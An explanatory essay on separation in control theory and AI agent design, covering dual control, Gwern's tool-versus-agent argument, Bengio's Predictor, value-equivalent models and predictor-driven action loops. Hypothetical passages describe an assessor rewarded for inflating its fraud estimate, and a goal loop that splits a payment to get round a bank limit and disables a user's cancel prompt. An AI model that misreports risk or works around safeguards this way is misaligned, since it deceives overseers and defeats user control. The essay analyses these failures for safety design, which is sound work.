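An autopilot that holds a boat near a buoy estimates the boat's position from noisy readings and uses the engine to correct it. Three conditions make this problem unusually easy. The system is linear, so the next position is a weighted sum of the current position, the engine's push and a random disturbance. The noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve. The penalty is quadratic, so it grows with the square of the distance from the buoy and the square of the engine's push.

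Under these conditions, the separation principle holds. The best controller applies a fixed rule to the best estimate:

u = −K × x̂

Here u is the engine's push, x̂ is the estimated position, and K is a number engineers can compute in advance from the boat's dynamics and the costs. One engineer can design the estimator without knowing the goal, and another can design the rule as if the position were known exactly. Treating the best estimate as the truth is called certainty equivalence.

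*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example of a boat whose controller learns no more from one action than from another. The boat's estimated position has a variance of 1, drift adds another 1, and the next reading has noise of variance 1. After the reading, the remaining variance is 1 / (1/2 + 1/1) = 0.67, whether the boat stays put or moves two units, because the engine shifts the estimate by a known amount without changing its uncertainty.

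Corva then makes the sensor less accurate with distance, so that its noise variance is 1 + x² at position x. Staying at zero still leaves the position estimate with a variance of 0.67, but moving to position 2 raises the noise variance to 5 and leaves the estimate with a variance of 1 / (1/2 + 1/5) = 1.43. Engineers call this a dual effect, because the action changes both the boat's position and how well the controller will know it.

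Even in the easy case, the principle was hard to prove. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) traces the difficulty to the circular dependence between control and observations, which some early proofs did not properly address. *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (Houska, 2023) describes two kinds of system for which the principle fails. In some nonlinear systems, the controller's actions affect how informative later measurements are. In systems with hard limits, the controller must allow for errors in its estimate to be sure of staying within those limits. Office work for an AI agent often has both features, since the agent must open files to find out what is in them and some mistakes are unacceptable.

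### Paying for information

In the early 1960s, the engineer Alexander Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" for problems in which a controller must both steer a system and probe it to learn how it responds. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies perhaps the simplest version, in which an action u has an unknown effect b and the controller observes b × u plus noise of variance 1.

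Imagine an agent that runs a shop and can raise or lower a price by u. This changes the weekly profit by b × u − u²/2. The agent knows the second term, which limits how far it is worth moving the price. It doesn't know b, which is positive if the current price is too low and negative if it is too high. Its best estimate of b is 0, with a variance of 1. After a week at the new price, the remaining variance is

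1 / (1 + u²)

so u = 0 teaches the agent nothing, u = 1 leaves a variance of 0.5, and u = 2 leaves 0.2.

An agent that treats its best estimate as the truth doesn't change the price. It therefore learns nothing and keeps making the same choice every week. Its estimate is as accurate as its data allow, and its action is the best one for that estimate.

The agent could instead try u = 2 for one week, at an expected cost of 2²/2 = 2, and then fix the price for the next 25 weeks. If m is the new estimate of b, the best price change is u = m, which earns an expected m²/2 a week. On average, m² equals the variance that the trial removed, 0.8, so the 25 weeks earn an expected 25 × 0.8/2 = 10. The expected net gain is 8, and no other size of trial does better.

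Acting to gain information isn't always worthwhile. If the shop closes after the first week, u = 0 is the right choice. Wang and colleagues show that, for a single decision, certainty equivalence can remain optimal even when actions produce information, if that information doesn't change expected future costs.

Caution can make the failure to learn worse. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that tries to bring a quantity x to zero without knowing the effect b of its push. Let μ be the estimate of b and σ² its variance. With simple values for the other constants, the two standard rules are

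certainty equivalence: u = −μx / (1 + μ²)

cautious control: u = −μx / (1 + μ² + σ²)

If x = 1, μ = 1 and σ² = 98, the first rule gives a push of −0.5 and the cautious rule gives −0.01. With noise of variance 1, the larger push cuts the variance of b from 98 to about 4, although it might also send x far in the wrong direction. The cautious push only cuts it to 97, so the controller hardly acts and learns little about b. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. A gate that blocks every action of unknown safety can get stuck in the same way if taking those actions is the only way to get evidence about their safety.

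Finding the best balance is extremely hard. Klenske and Hennig note that even their one-variable problem has no exact formula once the controller looks two steps ahead, so engineers use approximations. Often they can skip the problem by designing the controller as if their estimates were correct, an approach called certainty equivalence. Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, cite a proof that this approach is nearly optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs, but warn that it may fail to keep a system stable when uncertainty is large.

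None of these results requires one component to do both jobs. In the shop, a separate assessor could report that b has mean 0 and variance 1, and that a trial of u = 2 would cut the variance to 0.2. The actor could then weigh the trial's benefit against its drawbacks. But the assessor's designer has to know that the actor will need such forecasts, so the two components are not designed independently even though they can run separately.

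### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only advise, because they have both economic and intelligence advantages.

The economic reason is that people slow a system down. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People can also make the results worse. In contests where people teamed up with chess programs, the people contributed a great deal at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Customers also mostly want the result. For example, someone who asks for directions would usually rather be at the destination.

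Gwern's most telling example is YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted which video a user would watch next to one trained by reinforcement learning on the later effects of its recommendations. The project's lead author called this YouTube's largest single-launch improvement in two years, and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". Consequence invariance rules out this kind of training, which YouTube had a strong commercial reason to use.

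Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a safe tool, qualifies as one. Google presumably tests different versions on users and keeps those that increase usage. Drivers who follow the directions also change the traffic that the program measures. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent", whose goal comes from the business around it and is not written into its design.

The argument about intelligence is that learning itself involves choices. A system can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Suppose a bank asks for extra checks on payments above an unknown limit between $0 and $1,000. An assistant would need roughly 1,000 randomly chosen past payments to find the limit to within about a dollar. If it could choose the amounts, it would need only 10 test payments, because each one could halve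 the remaining range.

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent must match or beat the best tool. Gwern adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to benefit from exploration.

### How well the argument has held up

The proof compares how well the best possible systems perform and doesn't count the harm that a badly trained agent could do. Many of the choices on Gwern's list also need no outside permissions. For example, a model can decide how long to think about an email without being able to send one. Finding the bank's limit, however, requires making real payments.

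*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that science doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning, because predictions can be used to design experiments. In the shop, this would mean calculating the remaining variance for each possible trial and letting a person decide whether to run one. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on the Predictor adds conditions for using tools. A search or calculation must reduce the error on the current question, and its result may enter the Predictor only as evidence. If a learned component chooses the searches, developers should reward it for improving the predictions and not for what happens in the world afterwards.

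These conditions answer much of the argument about intelligence, but they don't remove the economic pressure. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler argues that specialised tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. So far, the market mostly supports Gwern's opposing view, as agents have spread, followed by automatic approval of their actions.

Recent achievements of large AI runs also support the claim that acting helps a system solve problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another in which it found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes. Work like this relies on trying something, checking the result and trying again. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that if developers run out of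 good training data, they may be able to use data that AI systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world.

But an agent can get this kind of feedback from a compiler or an isolated test machine, without access to anyone's email or bank account. The evidence for letting systems act in order to learn is therefore stronger than the evidence for giving them broad permissions. Separating the reader from the actor doesn't always hurt performance much, since Twin Agent fixed about as many bugs as an undivided agent. Isolation can fail, though, as it did before the Hugging Face attack.

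### How training can merge the parts

A system can have components labelled "world model" and "planner" without having beliefs that anyone can use on their own. MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model of its game and plans with it. The model predicts rewards, the eventual result and which moves are promising, but it isn't trained to predict what the board or screen will look like.

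Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the same expected values as the real world for the decisions it has to support:

Σₒ P̃(o | a) × V(o) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here P̃ holds the model's probabilities, P holds the true ones, and V(o) is the value of outcome o. The equation must hold for every action a, but the probabilities themselves can differ. For example, a model of one payment might look like this:

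| Outcome | Value | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right supplier gets the money | 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The payment bounces | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The wrong supplier gets the money | −10 | 0 | 0.25 |

The expected value is 5 in both cases, so a planner using this model would make the right decision. But an overseer who asked how often the wrong supplier gets paid would be told 25%, when the true rate is 0%. If the company later set the value of such a mistake to −100, the true expected value would still be 5, but the model's would fall to −17.5.

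Training on more varied goals reduces this problem, because only the true probabilities give the right total for every possible set of values. MuZero may well represent the board accurately, but its training objective doesn't guarantee it.

Rewarding an assessor for the actor's success creates a different problem. Suppose the actor pays only if the assessor reports a probability above 0.99, even for a $200 invoice, where 0.80 would be enough to justify paying. If the assessor reports its actual estimate of 0.95, the actor doesn't pay and gains nothing. If it reports 0.995, the actor pays, with an expected gain of 0.95 × $50 − 0.05 × $200 = $37.50. Training on the joint result therefore favours the false report.

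In this case the user benefits, but anyone who reads the report will think the risk of fraud is 1 in 200 when it is 1 in 20. The outcome is worse if developers reward completed payments and thefts are discovered only after training ends. The assessor then gets the highest reward for calling every account genuine.

Consequence-invariant training avoids this by keeping the actor's results out of the assessor's reward. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar barrier inside the Predictor. Its training score would have one part for explanations of past records and another for forecasts of future consequences. A "stop-gradient" would prevent the second part from altering the explanations. They haven't yet analysed whether this satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

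### How a predictor becomes an agent

Ordinary software can also build an agent around a predictor without retraining it:

```
while not goal_reached(history):
    action  = option with the highest P(goal | history, option)
    result  = run(action)
    history = history + [action, result]
```

The predictor considers one action at a time and estimates how likely the system is to reach its goal if it takes that action. The loop picks the best action, carries it out and queries the predictor again.

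Suppose the goal is "the invoice is paid" and the bank refuses the transfer because it exceeds a limit. The predictor might next accurately give retrying a 1% chance of success, asking the user 70%, and splitting the payment into smaller amounts 95%. The loop then splits the payment, which gets around a safeguard even though the predictor had no preference about the invoice and its predictions were honest. Actions that keep the loop running, such as turning off a prompt that lets the user cancel, can score well for the same reason.

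The loop is such an agent because it compares actions by how likely they are to bring about a particular result, and keeps adjusting until it succeeds. Acting on a prediction isn't enough to create one. For example, a weather forecaster doesn't become this kind of agent when someone takes an umbrella because of the forecast.

The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover such agents, and some safety properties survive the loop better than others:

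| Property | What happens to it in the loop |
|---|---|
| Software limits which tools can run | It survives, because it doesn't depend on the predictor |
| People can read the system's goal in its code | It survives for the final goal, but not for the steps the loop chooses along the way |
| Training never rewards the effects of answers | It survives only if nobody trains or selects the predictor using the loop's results |
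| The predictor resets after each question | The reset loses most of its value, because the loop supplies the history again |
| The predictor's estimates are right on average | This may not hold for the options that the loop selects |
| Each action passes a check for harm | The checks may not limit the total risk |

Selection makes the predictor's estimates less accurate for the chosen actions because the loop favours overestimates. Suppose 100 actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be around 75%, but that action will still succeed only half the time. Similarly, if the most effective actions tend to be risky, the ones that pass the gate will often be those whose risk the predictor has underestimated.

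Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 50 actions raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.1, and the increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The probability of the harm could then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%, although no single action looked dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a budget for the total increase in risk and dividing it among a limited number of outputs. Designers would first have to establish how the individual risks combine.

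An agent also needs a safe way to stop. The gate on a system that only answers questions can usually withhold an answer and leave things as they are. An agent that has cancelled an old payment but not yet sent its replacement may do harm by stopping there. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that an agent needs a conservative default action for when the proposed one looks too risky. The invoice assistant's default might be to restore the old payment and ask the user what to do, which is possible only if its designers have allowed it to restore payments.
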